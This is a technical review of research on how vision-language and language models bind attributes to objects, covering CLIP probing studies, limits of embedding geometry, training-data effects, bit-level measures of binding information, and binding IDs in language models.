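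Adding object vectors also approximates a scene's embedding less well when the images are more natural. Uselis and colleagues had an image generator draw 625 pairs of household objects with patterned surfaces, such as a striped mug beside a floral vase. The summed vectors identified the right scene 54% of the time, compared with 0.16% by chance.

*Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval* (2026) reports that colour accounts for 42.2% of the pairing errors when CLIP searches for scenes by cosine similarity. Changing only the affected object's vector in a caption corrected individual mispairings of attributes such as colour, but it did not work for shape, which CLIP's text vectors do not separate from the noun that names the object.

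### What untrained networks reveal about probes

To find out which parts of a vector the probes rely on, Uselis and colleagues subtracted the feature vectors or the object vectors and trained new probes on what was left. They did the same with untrained networks that had CLIP's architecture and random weights. A scene counts as correct for objects only if both of its objects score higher than every absent object.

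| | Images: features | Images: objects | Captions: features | Captions: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, nothing subtracted | 94% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP, feature vectors subtracted | 5% | 85% | 6% | 99% |
| CLIP, object vectors subtracted | 2% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Untrained, nothing subtracted | 76% | 71% | 94% | 60% |
| Untrained, feature vectors subtracted | 6% | 66% | 2% | 26% |
| Untrained, object vectors subtracted | 4% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

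The scores near zero are less informative than they look. A linear probe relies on differences between averages, such as the average vector of scenes that contain red and the average of scenes that don't, so subtracting those averages removes most of what the probe could use in any network. The 85% and 99% figures are more informative because they show that CLIP's vectors identify objects through something beyond the sum of their features.

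Uselis and colleagues also subtracted the vectors of the wrong objects as a control, and the probes still worked. But they used a fixed list of substitutions. For example, they subtracted the same wrong vector from the embedding of every scene with a red cube, and a probe can learn to detect that. In the untrained text network, this control raised the accuracy for objects from 60% to 93%.

A probe can recover both objects from an untrained network's image vectors 71% of the time, which matters for all the probe results in this section. It can do so because the network's random weights scramble images without erasing all the differences between them. A red elephant beside a blue zebra still produces a different vector from a blue elephant beside a red zebra, and the probe learns to undo some of the scrambling.

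A successful probe therefore shows only that the information passed through the encoder, not that training taught the encoder to bind. CLIP's lead over the untrained network, which is 25 points for images and 40 for captions, is the better measure of what its training contributed.

The same caution applies to a control in which Koishigarina and colleagues trained randomly initialised encoders to list the colours in a scene without assigning them to objects. They took the result as an example of a true bag of concepts. Probes for the colour of a given shape reached 66% accuracy on the image vectors and 85% on the caption vectors. A true bag of concepts would allow only 56%, so the text encoder must have kept much of the pairing even though its training never required it.

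Probes on a randomly initialised CLIP stayed at chance in the search for a red sphere among many objects. This makes the trained CLIP's success on that task harder to explain as image information that merely passed through the network.

### Why the pairing doesn't carry over to new objects

LABCLIP's failure on new coloured shapes raises the question of whether CLIP builds its object vectors by one general rule or by a separate rule for each object. Uselis and colleagues call the mapping from a scene's contents to its vector the binding function, and they measured its complexity by training a small neural network to imitate it.

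This predictor's input is a list of features rather than a picture or caption, such as that the first object is red and a cube and the second is blue and a sphere. From this list, it predicts the vector CLIP would produce for the scene. Uselis and colleagues trained it on scenes made from some of the possible objects and tested it on scenes made only from the others. They applied probes trained on CLIP's real vectors to the predictor's outputs.

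The best predictions contained the right features in 97% of the image scenes and all of the captions, but they rarely contained the right objects. The score for objects was at most 20% for images and 21% for captions, even with wide networks and 90% of the objects in the training data. Two kinds of predictor based on decision trees did worse.

Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's binding function is complex, meaning that the vectors for some objects are little help in predicting the vectors for others. They suggest that this prevents the vectors from the image and text encoders from matching. If both encoders followed the same simple rule, their vectors would match even for objects they had never seen, but if each encoder gives every object its own arbitrary vector, training has to align them object by object.

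This explanation fits LABCLIP's 1.29%, but the predictor may have scored poorly on images because the image sets contain only 24 or 96 possible objects, which gave it few examples from which to learn a rule. A lack of examples is a less likely explanation for captions, because the caption set has more objects and the score there is hardly better.

Dual encoders can learn a more general rule. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes of one or two objects, written as lists of symbols. They kept some objects out of training entirely, then tested whether the model could distinguish those objects from versions with swapped features.

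| Possible objects | Share needed in training | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | about 50% | about 200 |
| 2,500 | about 30% | about 750 |
| 125,000 | 30% to 40% | 37,500 to 50,000 |

With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on new ones jumped from below chance to almost perfect as the share rose from 30% to 40%. As the number of possible objects grows, the share needed falls, but the number needed rises steeply. A version that processed simple images, some with noise and overlapping objects, gave similar results.

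These models compare scenes and descriptions by cosine similarity, as CLIP does, so this method of comparison doesn't prevent binding. But their training was much more favourable to binding because it included queries for individual objects and wrong answers with swapped features, which CLIP's web captions rarely provide.

### Adding features and multiplying them

The predictor also works much better on the models that learned to bind, and even a small predictor can imitate them. Uselis and colleagues compared three formulas to find out what rule these models follow. In the formulas, cᵢₖ is the value of feature k (colour or shape) of object i. Each value has a vector u and a second vector vᵢ that depends on whether the value belongs to the first or the second object. Products multiply vectors position by position.

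- **Additive:** Σᵢ Σₖ u(cᵢₖ)
- **Product within each object:** Σᵢ Σₖ u(cᵢₖ) + Σᵢ Πₖ vᵢ(cᵢₖ)
- **Product over the whole scene:** Σᵢ Σₖ u(cᵢₖ) + Πᵢ Πₖ vᵢ(cᵢₖ)

The additive formula sums concept vectors regardless of which color belongs to which shape, so it gives a red square and a blue circle the same vector as a blue square and a red circle.

Suppose each v is a single number, +1 for red or square and −1 for blue or circle, whichever object has the feature. The product in the second formula then adds a pairing number to the four feature positions.

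| Scene | Products | Pairing number | Scene vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) | +2 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 2) |
| Blue square, red circle | (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) | −2 | (1, 1, 1, 1, −2) |

The two scenes now have different vectors. The rule also applies to objects absent from the training data. A model that has learned the numbers for "red" from red circles and for "square" from blue squares can multiply them to represent a red square.

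The third formula has to distinguish the first object from the second, because otherwise it would multiply the same four numbers for both scenes and give the same result. With this distinction, it matched the trained models best, especially when there were many possible objects. Across about 500 models, it described the vectors well in the models that handled new objects well. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the idea that these models bind by something like multiplication. Applied to CLIP, the formula recovered features but almost no objects.

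### Weak text encoders as an explanation

An older explanation is that the bindings are lost in the caption vector. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a language model to reconstruct captions from the single vector a text encoder produces. They counted a caption as recovered only if every word was right.

From CLIP ViT-L/14's text embeddings, the language model recovered 81.8% of captions like "an orange cat", 48.4% of those like "a cat and a dog", and 23.6% of those like "an orange cat and a brown dog". Many errors attached an attribute to the wrong noun. With a text encoder that Kamath and colleagues trained for caption recovery, 92.9% of captions could be recovered on average, so a single vector can hold the information.

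These scores are compatible with the perfect accuracy of Koishigarina and colleagues' caption probes, because the tasks differ greatly. A probe picks one of eight colours for a known object and trains on captions with the same fixed wording. The language model trained on ordinary web captions and had to write the whole test caption without a single wrong word. The test captions also combined nouns at random, as in "a crab lifting a rhino". The probes show that the vector contains the pairing, although the language model's low scores show that it is hard to extract.

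Text encoders could still contribute by storing the pairing too faintly. The image vector v has length 1, so its scores for a right caption t and a swapped caption t′ can't differ by more than the distance between the two captions:

v · t − v · t′ = v · (t − t′) ≤ |t − t′|

In *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, Lo (2026) measured the distance between the vectors of captions with the same words in 18 text encoders. Paraphrases need similar vectors, which limits how far apart two such captions can reasonably be. Lo therefore compared each pair with a neutral list of the same objects and attributes. If both captions have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − δ with that list, they can be at most 2√(2δ) apart, which is 0.4 for δ = 0.02.

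The encoders placed swapped captions only 25% to 35% as far apart as they could have without moving either one further from the neutral list. NegCLIP had the highest percentage. Across 14 models, the SugarCrepe categories with the smallest distances between captions were also the hardest, although this comparison involves only a handful of categories.

So the text encoder is part of the problem, but its existing vectors are enough to reach 95% on simple scenes once LABCLIP realigns them with a matrix.

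### A limit in the geometry of the shared space

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no training could fix these mismatches. They claim to prove that a space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity cannot both recognise basic content and bind attributes to objects.

1. The image of two objects should be similar to each of the objects and dissimilar to everything else. Kang and colleagues look for the vector that does this best, assuming that the vectors of all objects roughly cancel out when added. The best vector is the sum of the two object vectors, scaled to length 1.
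2. Giving an object an attribute should shift its vector slightly towards the attribute's text vector. They assume that "red" causes the same shift for a square as for a circle. The total for a red square and a blue circle is then square + circle + red + blue, with suitable weights, and exchanging the colours changes nothing.

The first step agrees well with the sums that Uselis and colleagues found in CLIP. The second is circular, because assuming that an attribute shifts every object equally already assumes a bag of concepts. Kang and colleagues show that adding random noise to the shift doesn't restore binding, but the pairing number in the example above depends systematically on the combination of colour and shape, so it isn't random noise.

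Doubling the numbers for the shapes turns that example into a counterexample. A red square is then (1, 0, 2, 0, 1), a blue square is (0, 1, 2, 0, −1), and the scene with a red square and a blue circle is (1, 1, 2, 2, 2). The scene's dot product is 7 with "red square" and 3 with "blue square". Both caption vectors have the same length, so the cosine is also higher for the right caption. Objects of the same shape are also more similar than objects of different shapes, as Kang and colleagues require. For two colours and two shapes, the same space can therefore be used both to recognise the features and to bind them.

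Lo formulates the requirements differently and reaches the same conclusion in general. Vectors that satisfy them exist, in as few as 2k dimensions for scenes of k objects, so any proof that dual encoders can't bind needs a further assumption. Lo proves one such limit for vectors built from the parts of a nested description by repeated multiplication and averaging. With each additional level of nesting, a swap changes the vector less, and at CLIP's size only a few levels remain distinguishable. This may matter for complicated sentences, but "a red square and a blue circle" isn't nested that deeply.

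Kang and colleagues also conclude that retraining CLIP or reprojecting its vectors can't help, but LABCLIP, which is a reprojection, raised the score on familiar coloured shapes to 95%. Kang and colleagues' own method keeps the vectors for individual words and image patches, computes the similarity between every word and every patch, and feeds the resulting grid to a small network. On a test of colour binding in photographs, it scored 95.7%, compared with 63.1% for the version of CLIP it uses. The improvement shows that the grid makes the pairing easier to extract, but it doesn't show that a single vector can't represent it. *BindCLIP* also matches words with patches while leaving CLIP unchanged.

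### Captions that rarely require binding

The remaining explanation concerns the training data. Lo puts a number on the weak incentive to bind that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had described. Consider training in which the model compares each image's right caption with one wrong caption. If a fraction π of the wrong captions are swapped copies, and a further fraction π′ happen to contain the same words, then ignoring the pairing raises the average penalty by at most about

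(π + π′) × log 2

If one wrong caption in 10,000 has the same words as the right one, learning binding lowers the training loss by only 0.00007. A model that gets every pairing backwards has only a slightly higher loss than one that ignores binding, which may help explain why some models score below chance.

LABCLIP's results are indirect evidence that swapped scenes in training batches help CLIP match captions to images. On the rendered shapes, it reached 95% even without added swapped captions, but that set has only 192 combinations, so ordinary batches often contain swapped scenes. On COCO's varied photographs, training without added swaps left the score on ARO's attribution test almost unchanged, at 64%.

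In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) tested the effect of the data by training small CLIP models from scratch on images of one or two handwritten digits with up to six attributes, such as colour, size and rotation. To make a realistic version of this data, they examined 100 web images with their captions. About 95% of the images showed several objects, but the captions mentioned only about 60% of the objects and gave most of them no attributes. About 90% of the images had an object that stood out from the rest.

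In the artificial data, an object that stands out is always in the centre and comes first in the caption. The ideal version of the data has no such objects. Every image shows two digits and every caption mentions both, with an average of 3.5 attributes per digit. The scores below measure how often the model chooses the right caption over one with a single attribute swapped, so chance is 50%. They include only images in which the model recognised the attribute on both digits.

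| Training | Colour | Size | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic data | 50.5% | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Realistic data, larger vectors and batches | 54.7% | 65.5% | 74.0% |
| Realistic data with swapped captions added | 77.1% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Ideal data | 94.7% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Ideal data, larger vectors and batches | 100.0% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Ideal data, but 90% of images with a standout object | 55.7% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
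| Ideal data, but few attributes in captions | 51.4% | 60.3% | 53.7% |

With the same network and the same kind of training, changing the training data raises accuracy at matching colours to objects from chance to nearly perfect. Most of that gain is lost if one object often stands out, because the model can then match that object's features and neglect the other object. Most of it is also lost if captions seldom mention attributes, because few captions then contain two attributes that could be confused.

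Binding scores rose as captions gave more attributes per object, up to about 3.5, and then fell. When a caption contains a dozen attributes, the list alone is usually enough to distinguish it from every other caption in the batch, so the model can again do without learning which attribute belongs to which object.

The trends also held for combinations of digits and attributes that were missing from the training data. This agrees with the results from the models that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch, and it makes the data explanation stronger than the geometric one, because dual encoders learn to bind when their training requires it. The data explanation is also compatible with the misalignment that Koishigarina and colleagues found. Each encoder can retain the pairing in its own form, but training does little to align the two forms if matching captions seldom depends on the pairing.

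It is less certain how much a full-sized CLIP would benefit from better captions. Gurung and colleagues estimated the realistic settings from only 100 images, and their definition of a standout object is a simplification. They did not repeat the experiment on web photographs because annotating enough of them would have been too expensive.

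## How much binding information the vision encoder's tokens carry

CLIP compares a caption with one vector per image, taken from a summary token, but a generative model's language layers receive all the patch tokens. If the patch tokens contain attribute-object pairings that the summary token lacks, a generative model has more binding information available than CLIP does. Huang and colleagues measured, in bits, how much binding information each kind of token contains.

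### Binding information in bits

The measure uses the two codes from the first section, the feature code F and the object code O, which record the features and the conjunctions in a scene. H(O) is the entropy of the object code, or the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the scene. If N object codes are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N bits. Z stands for the model's representation of the scene, and binding information is the amount by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty:

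I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Suppose there are four equally likely scenes: a red square with a blue circle, a green star with a yellow triangle, and the same two scenes with their colours swapped. H(O) is then 2 bits. A bag of concepts reveals which features are present but leaves two scenes possible, so H(O | Z) is 1 bit and the binding information is also 1 bit. That seems too generous for a representation without any pairings. Huang and colleagues therefore also calculate a version that subtracts the information about features:

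I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

The subtraction works because the object code determines the feature code. For example, a scene with a red square must contain red. For the bag of concepts, the subtraction gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

To estimate H(O | Z), Huang and colleagues train a probe that assigns probabilities to the possible object codes. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gives to the correct code. They show that

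loss = H(O | Z) + D,

where D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The loss is therefore at least H(O | Z), and H(O) minus the loss is a lower bound on the binding information. This guarantee doesn't extend to the version that subtracts features, because a weak feature probe makes the amount subtracted too small and the result too high.

### The ColorShape images

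The ColorShape dataset combines eight colours and eight shapes into 64 possible objects. For each image, Huang and colleagues chose six colours and six shapes at random, which gives 36 possible combinations. They drew 18 of these, making sure that every chosen colour and shape appeared, and scattered the objects without overlap. A probe has to classify each of the 64 objects as present in the image or absent.

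Of the 64 conjunctions, 46 are absent, so always answering "absent" gives a baseline accuracy of 71.9%. Knowing exactly which colours and shapes are present would not improve on this. It would rule out the 28 conjunctions that involve a missing colour or shape, but half of the other 36 are present, so guessing would get 18 of them right, for the same total of 46.

The entropy follows from counting scenes. There are 784 ways to choose six of the eight colours and six of the eight shapes, and 131 of these choices make up the test set. Each allows 8,058,525,440 different sets of 18 objects, so

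H(O) = log₂(131 × 8,058,525,440) = 39.9 bits.

Of these, 7.0 bits specify the features and the remaining 32.9 specify the pairings. The test set's choices of features never occur in training, but all 64 objects do. ColorShape therefore doesn't test whether a probe works for new conjunctions, as the images of Lewis and colleagues do.

### Summary token and patch tokens

Huang and colleagues probed DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on images without captions. They used three kinds of probe on the summary token: a linear one, a quadratic one that also uses products of pairs of numbers in the token's vector, and a four-layer neural network.

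The patch tokens were tested with an attention probe. It scores each token by its dot product with a query vector, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the tokens. The probe then uses a quadratic function of this average to predict whether the object is present.

| Tokens and probe | Wrong answers per image | Loss | Binding information | After subtracting features |
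|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 18 of 64 | | | |
| Summary token, linear | 11.3 | 34.2 bits | 5.7 bits | 0.3 bits |
| Summary token, quadratic | 6.7 | 22.0 bits | 17.9 bits | 12.5 bits |
| Summary token, deep network | 6.4 | 20.6 bits | 19.4 bits | 13.9 bits |
| Patch tokens, attention | 0.6 | 3.1 bits | 36.8 bits | 31.0 bits |

The attention probe has a loss of 3.1 bits, so it recovers 39.9 − 3.1 = 36.8 bits, or 92% of the total. The best probe on the summary token recovers 19.4 bits, or 49%. The information missing from the summary token is mostly about how features are paired, because probes can read the features themselves almost as well from the summary token as from the patch tokens. The best feature probe has a loss of 1.3 bits on the summary token and 1.2 bits on the patch tokens.

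The vector's size doesn't explain this, since about a thousand numbers have ample room for 40 bits. A shortage of training examples doesn't explain it either, since the deep network's loss was almost as high on its training images (19.9 bits). Another kind of probe might still extract more. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the summary token contains less than half the binding information rests on the assumption that the deep network extracts nearly all that the token holds.

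Each probe predicts the answer for a single object and is also given the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list. These answers help because the objects constrain one another. Once 18 have come up, for example, no more can follow. Without the earlier answers, the quadratic probe's loss rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

### What the quadratic probe's success implies

The quadratic probe recovers three times as much pairing information from the summary token as the linear probe does. The deep network has 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but recovers only 1.5 bits more. Most of the pairing information that these probes can extract is therefore available from products of two of the token's values.

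To see why products help, suppose a scene has one red object and one square, which may be the same object. One number in the vector is +1 if the red object is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and another records the square's side in the same way.

| Red | Square | Is there a red square? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Yes | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | Yes | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | No | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | No | −1 |

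No weighted sum of the two numbers separates the "yes" rows from the "no" rows, but their product does.

Huang and colleagues also tested a quadratic probe with shared weights. To detect a red square, it computes two vectors from the summary token, one with weights shared by all red objects and the other with weights shared by all squares. It then takes their dot product. This version has a sixth of the parameters, and its loss is only 2.4 bits higher. What the probe learns about "red" from one shape therefore largely works for other shapes.

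The linear probe's 0.3 bits probably understate the binding information it recovered. Someone who knew only which features were present, not how they were paired, would remove none of the baseline's errors. If they also kept count of the earlier answers, they could remove about 18%. The linear probe removed 37%, so it must have recovered some pairings.

Linear probes did much better on CLIP's vectors in the tests by Koishigarina and colleagues, but most of the test scenes had two objects, not 18.

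The quadratic result describes how a probe can read the pairing, not how the encoder stores it. In the example above, the vector records only where red is and where the square is, and the probe combines the two. Uselis and colleagues describe the scene vectors of CLIP and DINOv2 as approximate sums of object vectors, without products of this kind.

The image contains all the binding information, and Huang and colleagues prove that no layer can contain more than the layer before it. The 92% therefore means that DINOv2 preserves nearly all the pairings in a form that a fairly simple probe can read. Huang and colleagues tested only trained encoders, so it is unclear how much training contributes to this result. Uselis and colleagues could recover many objects even from an untrained network.

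### Occlusion, resolution and photographs

For other kinds of images, Huang and colleagues joined the summary token to the plain average of the patch tokens. The resulting percentages describe this compressed representation, not the full set of patch tokens, and give the share of pairing information that remains after subtracting features.

To vary occlusion, the researchers rendered CLEVR scenes from five camera heights. At the lowest height, where objects hide one another most, the probes recovered 45.0% of the binding information from DINOv2-Large. The share rose with each increase in height and reached 58.7% at the highest. Raising the camera also changes the viewing angle, so occlusion may not explain the whole difference.

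For photographs, they used Visual Genome and paired the 20 most frequent kinds of object with either 20 colours or 20 common attributes.

| Encoder | ColorShape, 7 colours and 7 shapes | CLEVR | Photographs, colours | Photographs, common attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

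Higher resolution helps CLIP on all four sets. The gain is largest on ColorShape, at 8.7 points, and is below one point on CLEVR and on the colours in photographs.

The scores for photographs are about as high as those for ColorShape but less reliable. Huang and colleagues could not count the possible scenes, so they estimated the entropy by assuming that objects occur independently. But in real photographs, some objects tend to appear together. A probe that recognises a street can predict certain objects without detecting each one, and the measure may count this as binding information.

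### Whether two patches belong to the same object

Some of the same researchers had earlier studied a different kind of binding. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to decide whether two patches of a photograph lie on the same object. It computes

x · (W y) + b

from the patches' tokens x and y, where W is a learned matrix and b a learned number, and converts the result into a probability.

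The probe was right 90.2% of the time with tokens from DINOv2-Large, 84.2% with an encoder trained on labelled photographs, 82.9% with CLIP, and 76.3% with MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. For comparison, always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time, and a threshold on the distance between the two tokens reaches 77.2%. The weak result for MAE shows that the signal depends on how an encoder is trained, not just on its architecture.

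Tokens could carry information about which patches belong together without carrying information about which features do, or the reverse. Two patches inside a red square are both red, so a probe could group them by colour even if neither token contained anything about the shape. Conversely, a token from the middle of the square could encode both "red" and "square" without indicating which other patches belong to the same object.

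The encoders also rank differently on the two abilities. DINOv2-Large is better than CLIP at grouping patches, but CLIP scores higher on three of the four image sets in the table above, even at the lower resolution. This comparison is rough because one study used individual patch tokens and the other used a compressed representation.

Grouping can also weaken in later layers. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars. DINOv2's middle layers distinguished the cars, but its last layers increasingly treated their patches as parts of one object. Each patch's position became harder to decode at about the same depth. The researchers suggest that the network uses position to separate similar objects and later discards it. This evidence comes from a single constructed image, but a larger study found a related weakness.

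Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, repeated the test with DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 and measured how the results changed with the distance between patches. On the largest objects, the probe for DINOv3 gave two patches of the same object an average probability of 0.74 of belonging together when they were at most three patches apart, and 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. CLIP showed a similar decline. Since two patches of one object are usually close together, an overall accuracy such as 90.2% is weak evidence that a probe can match distant parts of an object.

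The probes also classified two objects as one more often when both were of the same kind. The difference was 12 to 13 points, and it remained when Singal compared pairs at equal distances. These errors could contribute to binding errors in groups of cars or cups, although Singal did not test whether the objects' colours are also mixed up in the tokens.

When Singal compared objects of the same size, occlusion had no effect on grouping. In Huang and colleagues' scenes, however, occlusion reduced the information about which features go together. The images and methods differ, but this is another reason not to treat grouping and feature binding as the same ability.

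### Selecting patches before combining them

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, tested where the information becomes hard to read. They kept a SigLIP encoder unchanged and compared four ways of reducing its output to one vector: the encoder's own summary, the plain average of its 729 patch tokens, a foveated readout, and an oracle that averages only the tokens covering the target. The foveated readout, which resembles Huang and colleagues' attention probe, learns which tokens to weight most heavily without labels for the target's location. A small classifier then answers from the resulting vector.

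In the main task, each image contains one target, a circle or upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these share only the target's colour, and others only its shape. The classifier has to identify the target's colour and shape. The researchers made a second version of each image by swapping the target's colour or shape with that of another object, which kept the total number of each colour and shape the same. A readout passes only if the classifier is right on both versions.

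A second task uses only black shapes, and a third uses photographs.

| Readout | Coloured shapes | Black shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | | | 2.3% |
| Summary | 3.2% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| Average of all patches | 3.5% | 58.9% | 4.3% |
| Foveated | 93.5% | 93.7% | 17.0% |
| Oracle | 99.3% | 97.9% | 33.0% |
| Random guessing | 2.8% | 25.0% | 1.0% |

In the paired test on coloured shapes, the summary and the average do little better than random guessing, although both score at least 99.6% when the target is alone. A pure bag of concepts would score zero, because it has the same vector for both versions and therefore gets at least one wrong. On single images with 10 to 19 distractors, the average scores 65.7%, far above the 16.7% expected by chance. The paired test shows that this score comes mostly from the overall mix of colours and shapes.

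Averaging makes the target's contribution very small. If changing the target affects M of the N patch tokens, the average changes by about

(M / N) × the mean change in those M tokens.

A target 28 pixels wide covers at most nine of the 729 patches, so the average retains about 1% of a change to the target. Every other object also affects the average. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that, by their measure, changing the irrelevant objects moved the average 7 to 15 times as much as changing the target did. For the foveated readout, changing the irrelevant objects had about 0.3 times the effect of changing the target.

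The average also fails often on the black shapes, where the task doesn't require binding. Only the target has one of the two target shapes, so a complete list of the shapes present would be enough to solve the task. The average fails because a small object barely changes it when larger ones are present. Some of its failures on coloured shapes may have the same cause.

### Two questions about objects of the same kind

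The photographs come from GQA, a collection of images with labelled objects. Michalkiewicz and colleagues looked for pictures with exactly two objects of one kind in different colours and wrote a question about each object. For a picture with a brown animal above a white one, the questions are "What color is the above animal?" and "What color is the below animal?" A readout passes only if the classifier answers both correctly, so naming the picture's most prominent colour is not enough.

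The summary and the average stay the same for both questions, because only the classifier receives the question's text. Both score barely higher than a classifier that never sees the picture. In the foveated readout, the question determines which patches receive the most weight, and the score rises to 17.0%, or 25.4% with the newer SigLIP 2 encoder. Choosing the patches before combining them therefore helps on photographs too, although most pairs still fail. Some of the failures are due to wrong labels and objects with several colours.

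Michalkiewicz and colleagues take the oracle's 33.0% as evidence that the patch tokens contain more colour information than the foveated readout finds. However, in their appendix they describe the oracle for this task differently, as a crop of the object enlarged to fill the encoder's input. If so, the encoder processed the object in more detail and mostly without its neighbour, and the 33.0% would not show what the original tokens contain.

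### Giving the question to the vision encoder

The encoders discussed so far produce the same tokens whatever the question is, so selection based on the question can begin only after encoding. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) instead trains a vision transformer that receives the question while it processes the image. The study labels scenes by conditions derived from the question and uses representational similarity analysis to find the layers where the vectors group by those conditions.

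The study describes three stages. The middle layers separate scenes that contain the object in question from scenes that don't, which the study calls feature binding. Later layers divide these scenes further by the particular object, and the final layer groups them by answer. Evidence from both similarity and activation patching supports this order.

This shows that a vision encoder can do some of the selection usually left to the language layers, but not that CLIP or DINOv2 does so, because neither receives a question. Separating scenes by whether they contain an object is also easier than recovering every pairing in a ColorShape image.

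*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) reports that another encoder of this type fell from 67.4% to 13.1% accuracy on GQA when it was given neutral prompts such as "Caption the image" instead of specific questions. This drop doesn't show whether the question improves binding in particular, since a model needs to know the question to answer it at all.

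### Whether a later model can use the information

The attention probe and the foveated readout both compare a query with every patch token and average the tokens that match. An attention operation in a generative model's language layer can do much the same, so such a layer could plausibly retrieve the pairings.

Huang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of 64 known objects on 39,200 labelled scenes. A language model has to find whatever object the question describes, in any wording, after the projector has converted the tokens and perhaps merged some of them, and the probe results don't show that it learns to do this.

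Li and colleagues tested whether DINOv2 itself uses the same-object signal. They isolated the part of each patch token that their probe relies on, shuffled these parts among the patches of an image, and retrained simple classifiers to outline objects from the altered tokens. The overlap with the correct outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects, and from 44.1% to 39.2% when the task was only to label each region by kind. The second task doesn't require separating objects of the same kind, so the shuffling must also have damaged other information. The larger drop for individual objects suggests that the same-object signal matters too, but neither task involves answering questions.

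In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) connected vision encoders to language models and compared patch tokens with slots, a small set of vectors that are each meant to represent one object. With DINOv2 as the encoder and Vicuna-7B as the language model, patch tokens scored 67.4% on RefCOCO, a test of locating the object that a phrase describes. The best slot method scored 45.1%, even though slots separate the objects in advance. The language model evidently benefits from details in the patch tokens that the slots discard. Binding errors still occur with patch tokens, and Dey and colleagues attribute them mainly to the language model.

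## How the language layers find an object and retrieve its attributes

The patch tokens of a good vision encoder contain most of the object-attribute pairings in a scene, but the language layers still have to retrieve the one needed to answer a question. Research on how they do this began with text-only language models, which also have a binding problem.

### Binding IDs in text

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, the model has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model LLaMA-30B marks the two members of a pair with a shared binding ID, which it adds to their vectors:

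vector for name e in pair k = f(e) + b(k)

vector for country a in pair k = g(a) + c(k)

Here f(e) represents the name and g(a) the country, while b(k) and c(k) depend only on k, the pair they belong to. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with the same k as Bob.

If this is right, the ID should not depend on the country. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vector for "France" with the vector for the first country in a different passage, and the model then placed Alice in the new country's capital. They also changed the position encodings to swap the positions of "Alice" and "Bob". The answers hardly changed, so the ID is not simply a word's current place in the sequence.

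They could also edit the IDs by arithmetic. The difference between the second country's vector and the first's, averaged over many passages, is an estimate of c(1) − c(0), because the effects of the particular countries cancel out. Adding this difference to the vector for "France" and subtracting it from the vector for "Thailand" should make the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

| Question about | No edit | Countries' IDs swapped | Names' IDs swapped | Both swapped |
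|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 99% correct | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Second person | 100% correct | 3% | 1% | 99% |

Replacing the differences with random vectors left accuracy at 97% or higher. The last column is the most convincing because swapping both sets of IDs restores the correct pairs. If the edits merely damaged the vectors, two edits would do more harm than one. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model, but they also found a question-answering task that models solve in another way.

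*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found, across nine models and ten tasks, that looking up a pair by its place in a longer list, such as "the second pair", works well near the beginning and end but becomes unreliable in the middle. There the models also depend on two other mechanisms, one of which matches the words themselves. This is compatible with the test in which "Alice" and "Bob" traded places, because a model could store "second pair" in a word's vector while reading, and the label would then move with the vector.

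Training on images can change which mechanism a model uses. *Seeing to Generalize* (ICML 2026) trained a small transformer to look up coloured shapes in text lists of up to eight items. The model relied almost entirely on each item's position in the list and got only 37.2% right on longer lists. After further training that included pictures of the shapes, where an object can appear anywhere, it matched items by content instead, which the paper calls symbolic binding. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%. Qwen3-VL also relies more on content than the text-only Qwen3 does, but the difference was small in the two previous generations of Qwen.

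### Linking a picture to a text

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, tested whether binding IDs also connect images with words. In their Shapes task, a picture shows two solids, such as a green sphere and a red cube, and the accompanying text states that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. The model is asked what the sphere contains. To answer, it has to find the sphere's colour in the picture and then the item matched with that colour in the text. If it uses binding IDs, the sphere's image tokens, the word "green" and the letter P should all have the same ID.

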